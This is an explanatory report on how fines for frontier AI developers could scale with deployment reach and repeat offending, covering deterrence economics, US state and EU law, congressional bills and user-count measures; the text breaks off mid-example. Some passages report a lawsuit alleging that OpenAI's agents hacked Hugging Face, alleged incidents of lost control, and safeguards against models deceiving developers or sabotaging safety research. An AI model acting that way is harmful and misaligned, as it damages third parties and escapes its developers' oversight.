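# Penalties for AI developers that rise with deployment reach and repeat offending

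## How a fine changes a company's decision

A penalty schedule is a rule that sets the size of a fine based on the facts of a violation. The simplest schedule is a flat fine, the same for every offender. Many regulators instead raise the fine with the number of people a product reaches, and raise it again if its maker has broken the rules before. European data protection authorities, the US Federal Trade Commission and the EU's regulators of large online platforms all use versions of this approach. Since 2025, US states have begun to write penalties for companies that build the most capable AI.

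It is unclear whether a penalty that rises with reach and repeat offending gives an AI developer a reason to spend money on safety that it would otherwise save, and which companies such a penalty favours. A fine that grows with the number of users falls hardest on companies that already have many, but an established company can also absorb a fine that would put a newcomer out of business. Both questions depend on how a company weighs a possible fine against a certain saving, for which economists have a fairly simple account.

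### The companies and the violations

The new state laws call companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, frontier developers. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, and both states reserve civil enforcement for large developers, as the law firm Davis Polk points out. A company below the revenue threshold could therefore train a frontier model, break the rules and owe no civil penalty under either Act.

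California and New York penalise the same conduct: a missing or deficient safety document, a forbidden false statement, an unreported incident and a failure to follow the developer's own safety framework. New York's list is in the State Senate's *Section 1427*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The framework sets out how a company tests its models for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. California does not prescribe any particular test, but a developer that promises one in its framework commits a violation if it skips it.

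It can be hard to settle whether a company has kept such a promise. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In July, safety experts were asking about the same safeguard again, according to Fortune (2026).

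Under both Acts, a release that hurts people is a violation only if the developer also broke one of the listed duties. Prosecutors can use older laws in other cases. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which hundreds of the company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's general statutes against unfair business practices and public nuisance. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

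### The expected penalty

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats an offence as a choice like any other: people offend when they expect to do better by it than by using their time and money elsewhere. For a company, write *p* for the probability that a regulator catches and fines it, *F* for the fine and *g* for what it gains by violating. The expected penalty is *p* × *F*, and the company complies when

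*p* × *F* > *g*, which is the same as *F* > *g* / *p*.

Suppose a developer can save $50 million by skipping safety work before a release, and regulators catch one in ten companies that do this. A $400 million fine then has an expected cost of $40 million, so on average the company comes out $10 million ahead by skipping the work. The fine has to exceed $500 million before compliance is cheaper. Better detection lowers this threshold. If regulators caught one violator in four, it would be $200 million.

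A fine above *g* / *p* stops the violation however much or little harm it would have done. Economists usually aim instead to make the company bear that harm. The survey *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) gives the formula for such a fine as harm divided by probability, *h* / *p*, and traces it to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. The expected fine then equals *h*, so a company breaks the rule only when its gain is larger than the harm. If the skipped work would have prevented $2 billion of expected harm, then with a one-in-ten chance of detection the fine should be $20 billion, forty times what it takes to stop the violation. If the work would have prevented only $30 million of harm, the fine should be $300 million. The company will then skip the work and risk the fine, and on this reasoning it should, because the work costs more than the harm it would prevent. Regulators who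 see a safety rule as a prohibition rather than a price will dislike that result.

Most of the difficulty is in estimating *p*. As Polinsky and Shavell note, a company responds to the probability it perceives, and AI developers have little on which to base an estimate. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators and had disclosed 27 of them to the public. The attorney general adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, from Hugging Face. No court has decided the suit, and an incident need not be a violation, so these claims do not give a value for *p*. They do suggest that *p* is low for misconduct inside a laboratory that leaves no outside victim to complain.

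Legal errors weaken deterrence further, whether they clear violators or penalize compliant companies. Suppose that a regulator who has caught a real violator loses the case 20 percent of the time, and that a compliant company under the same scrutiny wrongly loses 10 percent of the time. Complying then lowers the chance of a fine by only 70 percentage points, from 80 percent to 10 percent, so the fine in the example has to rise from $500 million to about $714 million to have the same effect. Disputes over ambiguous frameworks make both kinds of error more likely.

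Regulators also have to choose between fining a dangerous act and waiting to fine the damage it causes. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the state can fine a shipper for storing chemicals in a substandard tank or for a spill. If skipping a test creates a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10 billion accident, and detection is certain, a $100 million fine for skipping it deters as well as a $10 billion fine after the accident. Companies are more likely to be able to pay the smaller fine. But someone has to estimate the danger in advance, which is harder than measuring damage that has already occurred. California and New York have both chosen to fine the act.

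A company that reports its own violation gives up its chance of escaping detection, so it needs an incentive to report. The survey's remedy is a lower fine for companies that report themselves. If the full fine is $600 million and the chance of detection is one in ten, a company that stays silent faces an expected penalty of $60 million. If the regulator reduces the fine to $59 million for a company that reports itself, the company does better to report, and the deterrent against violations hardly weakens.

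### Harm, gain and ability to pay

A regulator can base a fine on the harm done, the offender's gain or the offender's wealth. The formula *h* / *p* starts from harm. A gain-based fine takes away what the company made or saved. It seems more practical for AI, because the cost of a skipped test is easier to establish than the harm the test might have prevented.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, found a serious weakness in gain-based liability. If a person would gain $1,000 from a harmful act and the court will put the gain at $950, the person would keep $50 and so goes ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. They calculated the loss in total welfare for a million people whose gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100, and who knew in advance how the authority would err. When the authority misjudged both gain and harm by at most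 $1, welfare fell 32 percent below its best level under gain-based liability and less than 1 percent under harm-based liability. When the error about harm could reach $25, the losses rose only to 35 and 4 percent.

The result applies to a fine that equals the estimated gain. A fine set at a multiple of the gain leaves room for error, and US racketeering law, for example, allows fines of up to twice the gross profits. Harm is also hard to estimate, because a court may be tempted to put it at zero when a company skips a test and nothing goes wrong. But an error in estimating harm matters little when the harm is much larger than the saving. If a regulator estimates $10 billion of expected harm at only $5 billion, a fine based on that estimate will still deter a company from skipping a test to save $50 million.

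Becker holds that a fine should depend on the total harm and not directly on the offender's income, whereas Bentham thought that "pecuniary punishments should always be regulated by the fortune of the offender". On Becker's view, a company weighs the fine against the money it would save by breaking the rule, so a $600 million fine deters a giant and a mid-sized firm equally if each would save $50 million and could pay the fine. Fines set as a share of turnover, a company's annual sales, follow Bentham. They can also fit Becker's argument to the extent that companies with larger sales have more users to harm or more to gain from a violation, though a conglomerate may make most of its sales from unrelated products.

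Legislators and prosecutors combine these bases. In the OpenAI case, California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, a fixed amount that does not depend on harm, gain or wealth. It also wants the defendants to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

### Why a worse act must cost more

If offenders respond only to *p* × *F*, the chance of being caught times the fine, then the cheapest policy in Becker's model is to catch almost nobody and fine those few enormously, since detection costs the state money and raising a fine does not. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, objected that offenders also choose how much wrong to do. A thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars "had just as well take $5,000". A worse act therefore has to carry a larger expected penalty, to give offenders a reason to stop at the lesser one. Economists call this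 incentive marginal deterrence.

A flat fine can deter a small violation but leave a larger one profitable. Suppose a developer must run two safety tests that cost $30 million each, and the fine for any release with incomplete testing is $450 million. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected penalty is $45 million. The developer will not skip one test, because that saves only $30 million, but it will skip both, because that saves $60 million.

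Fines that rise with the seriousness of a violation give a company a reason to avoid the worse ones. But Polinsky and Shavell point out that leaving a large enough gap between the fines for bad acts and worse ones may require setting the lowest fines too low to deter anyone. Regulators can also make detection more likely for more serious acts, and Stigler expected states to pursue larger offenders more persistently anyway.

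### The four parts of a schedule

A penalty schedule that rises with reach and repeat offending has a starting amount, a measure of reach, an increase for repeat violations and a statutory cap. The starting amount is the fine before the other three apply, and it should already be higher for concealing an accident than for filing a document late. California and New York both make the penalty depend on severity, but neither gives a formula for calculating it.

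Reach, the number of users, customers or people affected, serves as an imperfect substitute for harm, because a fault in a widely used product can hurt more people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, so the number of people using those versions would have been a poor measure of the damage. A repeat uplift raises the fine for a company with earlier violations. New York sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Polinsky and Shavell see a case for an uplift only where ordinary fines deter too little.

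The cap is the highest penalty the law allows, and it can undo the effect of the starting amount and the increases for reach and repeat offending. In a hypothetical schedule, the penalty starts at $20 million, triples for a product with more than 100 million users, doubles for a second offence and is capped at $100 million. A first violation costs a small developer $20 million, while the same violation in a widely used product costs $60 million. A second violation in that product would cost $120 million, but the cap reduces it to $100 million. A developer with a billion users and four earlier violations pays the same $100 million for its fifth. If the chance of detection is one in ten, its expected penalty is $10 million, compared with the $50 million it saves by skipping the work needed to comply.

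## The penalties written for AI developers so far

Three US states and the European Union have enacted penalties specifically for companies that build general-purpose AI models, and members of Congress have proposed several more. None of the schedules in the table below has all four parts. They set a cap and let a court or regulator choose any amount up to it, with no starting amount for the main violations. None uses a count of users, customers or downloads.

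| Law or proposal | Status | Cap | Rises with reach? | Rises for repeat offending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No | Yes, the cap triples |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | $3 million per later violation | No | Yes |
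| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, but the cap rises with turnover | No |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Introduced in July 2026 | $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for defying an emergency order | No | No, but each day is a new violation |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal, June 2026 | No figure | No, but the penalty rises with global revenue | Yes, with no figure |

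### California, New York and Illinois

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation, and the cap does not rise for repeat violations. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's (2025) analysis of the bill lists amendments that cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and exempt misleading statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith.

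New York's legislature made the same cut a few months later. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the Act originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, and that the amended Act allows up to $1 million and $3 million. The amendment cut both maximums by 90 percent but kept the maximum for later violations at three times the first. The smallest company that either state can penalise has revenue of just over $500 million, so the $1 million cap is at most 0.2 percent of a year's sales. Even the original $10 million would have been far less than the $50 million that the developer in the earlier example saved by skipping safety work.

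New York's law sets a higher maximum penalty for a "subsequent violation", but the New York State Senate's text of section 1427 does not define the term, which could matter in the first case. In one lawsuit by the attorney general over four separate failures, a company could owe up to $10 million if each failure after the first counts as subsequent, but only up to $4 million if a court must have ruled on one violation before the next can count.

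The state also requires large developers to file a statement of ownership and contact details every two years with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge a company $1,000 for each day it operates a frontier model without a current filing, plus any fees it owes. A full year of violations would cost $365,000 before fees. Only the state can collect penalties under the Act, because section 1427 gives private individuals no right to sue. A developer can still argue that someone else caused the harm.

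Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026. By October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed Illinois among the states that had enacted frontier laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal rules, puts Illinois's maximum penalty for later violations at $3 million, the same as New York's. Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to hire independent auditors. An auditor with access to a company's records may find violations that outsiders would miss, and so make a penalty more likely.

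Each state enforces its own law, so a developer that breaks a promise in its safety framework could owe penalties in all three for the same conduct. The total for a first offence would still be a few million dollars.

### The first accusation under California's law

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 about a month after the law took effect, and the accusation gives some idea of how a penalty case might run. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The framework requires the disputed safeguards for models with that rating, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

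OpenAI argued in its defence that the safeguards apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown that ability in testing. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim that the framework was ambiguous.

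A court would have to decide what the framework required and then whether the model had the ability in question, and OpenAI has the best evidence on the second point. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan wrote that penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on severity and duration. Because the cap is $1 million per violation, the total can pass $1 million only if the court finds more than one violation. A prosecutor might count the missing safeguards as one violation and a misleading statement about them as another, for a maximum of $2 million.

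Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a very low floor, since a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. Because the penalty applies to broken promises, a company can lower its risk by making fewer promises or wording them more loosely. A larger fine would encourage companies to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them. Minimum requirements for the plan's content would limit the second effect.

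### The EU's cap on turnover

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The maximum fine is therefore €1.5 billion for a company with €50 billion in sales, and €15 million for one with €10 million in sales, which is more than its annual sales. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

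The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it can fine four kinds of conduct:

- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- failing to answer a request for documents or information, or answering it misleadingly;
- ignoring an order to correct a problem;
- refusing the access the Commission needs to evaluate a model.

Article 101 applies its 3 percent cap to all four violations, including withholding information and refusing access. Christoph describes a lower ceiling for those two, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, but the article has no such tier. The maximum fine for refusing to cooperate is therefore the same as for the violation a company might be hiding. This is sensible, since with a much lower cap for obstruction, a company with something serious to hide would do better to obstruct.

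When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and keep the amount proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the company has made, either directly to the Commission or by signing a code of practice. Article 101 does not list the number of users or the company's record as factors. The Commission could treat wide use or a second offence as a sign of gravity, but the article does not require this or specify how much either should add to the fine.

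Under the Act, a model's reach can add to its provider's duties, but it does not change the maximum penalty for breaching any one of them. The definition of "systemic risk" includes a significant impact on the EU market due to a model's reach, and providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties.

Article 101 also refers to periodic penalty payments, sums charged for each day that a violation continues, but it sets no rate for them.

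### How the Commission imposes a fine

The European Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force eight days later, sets out the procedure but not the amounts.

The Commission can investigate before it opens a formal case. It can demand documents, test a model or request changes, and in urgent cases order interim measures, up to keeping a model off the market. It then opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. It receives the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the company can see the rest of the file unredacted, except for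 confidential internal documents of the Commission and other authorities, but they cannot pass on what they read.

The Commission then either fines the company or closes the case. If a business that builds on the model made the original complaint, the Commission must hear its views before closing the case. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks a binding commitment or if the decision to close relied on misleading information. The EU's Court of Justice can review any fine and cancel, reduce or raise it, so an appeal carries some risk for the company.

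The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years in total plus any time the case spends before the Court. If a developer breaks a rule in September 2026 and the Commission first requests documents in September 2030, the Commission has until September 2035, and further steps could extend this to September 2036 at the latest. For continuing or repeated conduct, the five years begin only when the conduct stops. Repetition therefore keeps a company exposed for longer but does not formally raise the fine.

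The long window only helps if the Commission has enough people to investigate. In May 2026, Christoph described the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and cited a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that the Commission employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that signed its code of practice and will send more information requests to those that did not. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed by then, and Meta had not. A company that signs can therefore expect less scrutiny, and the Commission also considers its commitments when setting a fine. If a company signed the code and then ignored it, those commitments might count against it, but the Act leaves this to the Commission.

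A case can also end without a fine. If a company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this with how the EU settles competition cases. The prospect of settling lowers a company's expected penalty, because the company may be able to break a rule, wait for the Commission to notice and then promise to stop.

### Daily penalties in Congress

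Bills in Congress mostly set penalties by the day. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation and treated each day as a separate violation. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the federal attorney general could sue for the penalties, as could state attorneys general in some circumstances, and the penalty sections would expire after three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

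In July Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill confined to frontier AI. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925. The bill keeps the $1 million daily penalty, so a developer required to publish a safety framework could owe up to $90 million for publishing it 90 days late. In California, the same delay would cost at most $1 million if a court treated it as one violation.

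The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the June draft might still be less strict than the state laws, because it limits a continuing violation to $1 million a day, whereas a state could in principle find several violations in one day. This difference seems unlikely to matter much, because two different violations on the same day would also count separately under the federal wording. The state penalty would be larger only if a court divided a single failure into many violations within a day, and kept doing so.

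Counting violations by the day gives a company a reason to stop quickly, but a violation's length can be a poor measure of its seriousness. Leaving a trivial document unpublished for two months could cost up to $60 million, while a false claim about a dangerous model, corrected the next day, might cost $1 million or $2 million. Prosecutors and courts can go below the maximum for the trivial document, but they cannot exceed it for the false claim. It is also unclear how to count the days when a developer releases a model without a test that its framework requires. A court might treat the release as a single act on a single day, or it might decide that the violation lasts until the company runs the test, which could make the penalty very large.

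The bill sets two other penalty rates. A large developer that operates without registering, or files false information when it registers, would owe a fixed $10,000 a day. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes emergency orders, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. A company that ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days could owe $450 million, close to the $500 million in the earlier example. If the model were publicly available, officials would be watching it, so the company's chance of escaping detection would also be much lower than one in ten. An order restricting use inside the company would be harder to check.

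Under this bill, a developer's size affects its duties but not its maximum penalty, which is $1 million a day. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Each tier adds duties, and the same cap applies to frontier developers too small for either tier.

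The bill could also raise the chance of a penalty. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year and send a redacted copy of the auditor's report to the federal attorney general. Very large developers would also need a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted records, who would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which would make it harder for a company to avoid penalties by promising little in its framework.

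State attorneys general who opt in could sue for the federal penalties, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would take precedence, so a company would not face both at once. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office says it targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. If Congress passed the bill, New York's and Illinois's higher penalties for repeat offenders, which the federal schedule lacks, would probably lapse.

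Two Senate proposals would set minimum daily penalties. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models for testing. Developers that refuse could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remains available without guidance from that testing, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal propose at least $1 million a day for developers that don't take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme, as the news site MeriTalk reports.

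If a developer saves $50 million by refusing to take part, Warner's minimum penalty would use up the saving after 500 days and the Hawley-Blumenthal minimum after 50. The government would probably detect most refusals, since an agency knows which well-known companies have not sent it anything. But a company could treat Warner's minimum as a fee, since it comes to only $2.1 million over the 21 days his bill allows for testing.

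Other proposals have no known penalties. In September 2026 Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. No text had been published, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a duty could make an unsafe design a violation even if the company had published every required document and followed its own framework. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Companies would then pay damages for harm whether or not a regulator fined them.

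### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic has made the proposal closest to a schedule that rises with both size and repeat offending, and it is one of the companies the proposal would apply to. Its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 recommended that civil penalties "escalate with repeated violations and scale with global annual revenue" (Anthropic, 2026). A separate Anthropic statement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for such penalties as part of a power to block or deter dangerous releases. That power would go beyond current law and the bills then before Congress.

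The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include well-funded companies with little revenue, which the California and New York penalties do not cover.

Under Anthropic's proposal, a government agency could seek penalties when a developer fails to carry out required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. The proposal does not list departing from the published framework, which is a violation in both California and New York. Instead, developers would have to certify each year that they had followed their framework, and a material misrepresentation would carry a civil penalty. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a company could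 then argue that it had honestly believed its reading of an ambiguous framework. The success of that defence would depend on how a legislature defined a misrepresentation.

Anthropic was less definite about how to stop the release of a dangerous model. As one option, it suggested that an agency could act when evaluators find a significant risk of catastrophic harm that a developer's safeguards do not adequately reduce. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse of this power, Anthropic suggested measures such as requiring the agency to go to court and confining it to a fixed list of violations. It presented these as choices for legislators, who could begin with a lighter version.

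The framework gives no rate for any penalty, so it is hard to judge how severe the penalties would be. A law that fined a company 0.01 percent of revenue for a first violation and 0.02 percent for a second would fit the wording, and so would one that started at 5 percent. A company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $2 million for a first violation under the first law and $1 billion under the second. The $2 million fine would be no more of a deterrent than the state penalties.

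The choice of revenue base also affects companies differently. Anthropic's proposal uses AI revenue to decide which companies the rules cover, but global revenue to set the penalty. Google earns most of its money from advertising, which would count toward its penalty, so it would pay far more than Anthropic for the same violation even if the two companies' models had the same number of users.

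## Measuring how widely a model is deployed

A penalty based on reach, unlike one based on revenue, requires some kind of count. Several existing rules already use the number of users to determine which companies have extra duties.

### User thresholds in existing law

The EU's Digital Services Act places an online platform or search engine in its strictest tier once it has 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT entered that tier on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission relied on numbers OpenAI had declared and classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks.

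Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider when it decides whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The annex also lists the number of registered end users but sets no threshold for it.

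China and South Korea have set much lower thresholds. China's rules for AI companions, in force since July 2026, require a safety assessment at 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A foreign AI company with a million average daily users in South Korea may have to appoint a local representative, according to the US International Trade Administration.

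A rough user count is enough for a threshold. According to *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon published only that its store had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. That is enough to place Amazon in a tier but not to calculate a fine of €1 per user, since both €46 million and €300 million would be consistent with the published figure.

### Six possible measures

Each measure of reach depends on someone's records, and a company that expects larger penalties for wider reach has a reason to keep the measured number low.

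| Measure | Who can count it | How a company could lower it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly or monthly users | The company that runs the app or website | Count only one feature, or ignore people who use it rarely | People harmed who never used the product |
| Registered business users | Whoever sells access to the model | Sell through a reseller that registers as one customer | Consumers, and the size of each business |
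| People affected | Investigators, usually after the harm | Keep poor records of incidents | Dangers that have not yet hurt anyone |
| API calls | Whoever hosts the model | Combine several requests into one | The number of people behind the calls |
| Users of products built on the model | The operator of each product | Spread sales across products too small to report | Products whose operators do not disclose the model |
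| Downloads of open weights | The site that hosts the files | Release through several sites | Copies passed on, and all use after the download |

Monthly users are the easiest to count, but the result depends heavily on the date. OpenAI reported 11.2 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the average for the six months to September 2026 at about 185.6 million. At €1 per user, a violation from October 2024 would cost €11.2 million using the count at the time, and almost seventeen times as much using the latest one. A model released without a required test has no users at the moment of the violation, so a penalty law would have to use something like the highest monthly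 count before the company fixed the problem.

OpenAI's EU user figures for ChatGPT cover only search, and the company warns against using them for other purposes. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls the 159.1 million search users reported before the designation "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU, since the chatbot often answers without searching the web. If a violation concerned the model itself, the search count would understate the model's reach.

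The number of people a model affects may be the measure closest to harm. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, defines reach more narrowly, as the number of people who interact with a model directly. It excludes people who only read AI-generated text or receive an automated decision, because including them would count almost every internet user. This makes sense for classifying models, but a penalty based on this definition would leave out the victims of a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam messages.

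API calls are requests that other software sends to a model through a programming interface. The researchers would rather count the accounts that make these calls, since one account can make any number of them. But an account may belong to one person or to an app with a million users, so counting accounts can greatly underestimate how many people use the model. Calls may be the better measure for AI agents, because one customer can run hundreds of agents around the clock. Even then, the same task might take one call or a thousand, depending on how a programmer wrote the software.

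To count people rather than accounts, Röttger and colleagues propose that every company offering access to a model, including those that build products on someone else's, report its monthly users of each model. Only companies with thousands of users or more would have to report, and the researchers expect there would be hundreds of them. A regulator would then add up the reports for each model. Someone who uses the same model through two products would be counted twice, an error the researchers consider negligible. It probably is negligible for deciding whether a model has passed several million users. But if the penalty rises with each user, the developer's lawyers will dispute the duplicates in figures that come from other companies' records.

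Downloads are the weakest measure. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which lets anyone run the model on their own computers. These developers may be unable to track its use well, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests asking the sites that host the files. Those sites can count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with millions of customers. Röttger and colleagues reject the measure because it cannot show how many people use a model in a given month, when use falls, or how much of that use is in the EU. A competitor could also easily inflate the count with a program that downloads the file repeatedly.

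To measure how widely a model is used, regulators could survey the public instead of asking the companies, but people seldom know which model a product runs on, let alone which version.

### Who does the counting

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU already charges the largest platforms a supervision fee, though not a penalty, in proportion to their average monthly users. TikTok challenged its 2023 fee, and the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) describes how the Commission calculated it. Companies had counted their users in different ways and with different precision, and some claimed that their data were confidential. The Commission therefore used one method for every service, with data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb.

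The court accepted the common method but annulled the decisions because the Commission had attached the method to each company's bill instead of putting it in a delegated act. A delegated act is a type of EU rule that requires consultation with national experts and to which the European Parliament and the Council can object. The annulled decisions stayed in effect temporarily, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A legislature that wanted to fine companies by their number of users would be wise to set the counting method in the law from the start.

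The judges also pointed out that the fee depends on each service's share of users, not on the absolute number. If the outside data undercount every service's users by 20 percent, each company still pays the right share. A per-user fine, however, would be 20 percent too low.

Plausible counts of a service's users can differ widely, as a dispute over the fashion retailer Zalando shows. Zalando claimed about 30 million users, an estimate based on the value of sales, while the European Commission counted more than 83 million. They disagreed over how many shoppers had seen information from outside sellers on the site. Zalando could not tell these shoppers apart from the rest, so the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the Commission was entitled to count everyone. At €1 per user, the two counts would produce penalties about €53 million apart. The ruling also suggests a useful default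 for a penalty law: counting all of a company's users when the company cannot separate them.

Some errors would remain even with an honest company and a fixed method. According to *EU Digital Services Act*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the Commission's guidance on the act lets companies leave out bots they can identify, but the duty to count users does not permit companies to track people to avoid counting them twice.

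Dishonest counts need their own penalty. If each user adds $1 to a company's fine, hiding 50 million users saves it $50 million. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine for a false count would have to exceed $500 million to deter this. The EU AI Act's cap would allow this for the largest companies. Regulators would also have little at first to check a company's figures against. The California report cites a 2024 transparency index in which developers scored 15 percent on average for disclosing how people use their models and what effects the models have, the lowest of any area.

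### When harm grows with the number of users

A per-user penalty assumes that a violation does roughly the same harm to each user. This fits a privacy breach that exposes everyone's conversations, or a fault that gives wrong medical information to one user in a thousand. It also fits the risks that concern Röttger and colleagues, such as political bias, stereotypes and misinformation, where slight effects on each person add up across millions. They think these harms are almost certainly happening already, and that even models that aren't especially capable can cause them.

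The same researchers write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". Catastrophic risk depends mainly on what a model can do and on who has access to it. More users do raise the chance that one of them is dangerous, but only up to a point. Suppose that one user in ten million would use a model to cause a catastrophe and would succeed. With *n* users, the probability that at least one does so is

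1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^*n*.

In this example, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 percent with 1 million users, 63 percent with 10 million and more than 99.99 percent with 100 million. Up to about a million users, the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of users. Between 10 million and 100 million, it grows by little more than half, while a per-user fine grows tenfold. The fine would keep pace with the harm only if each further catastrophe did as much damage as the first.

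The mismatch is much larger when the danger comes from a few users. Suppose two developers each commit a violation with an expected harm of $100 million:

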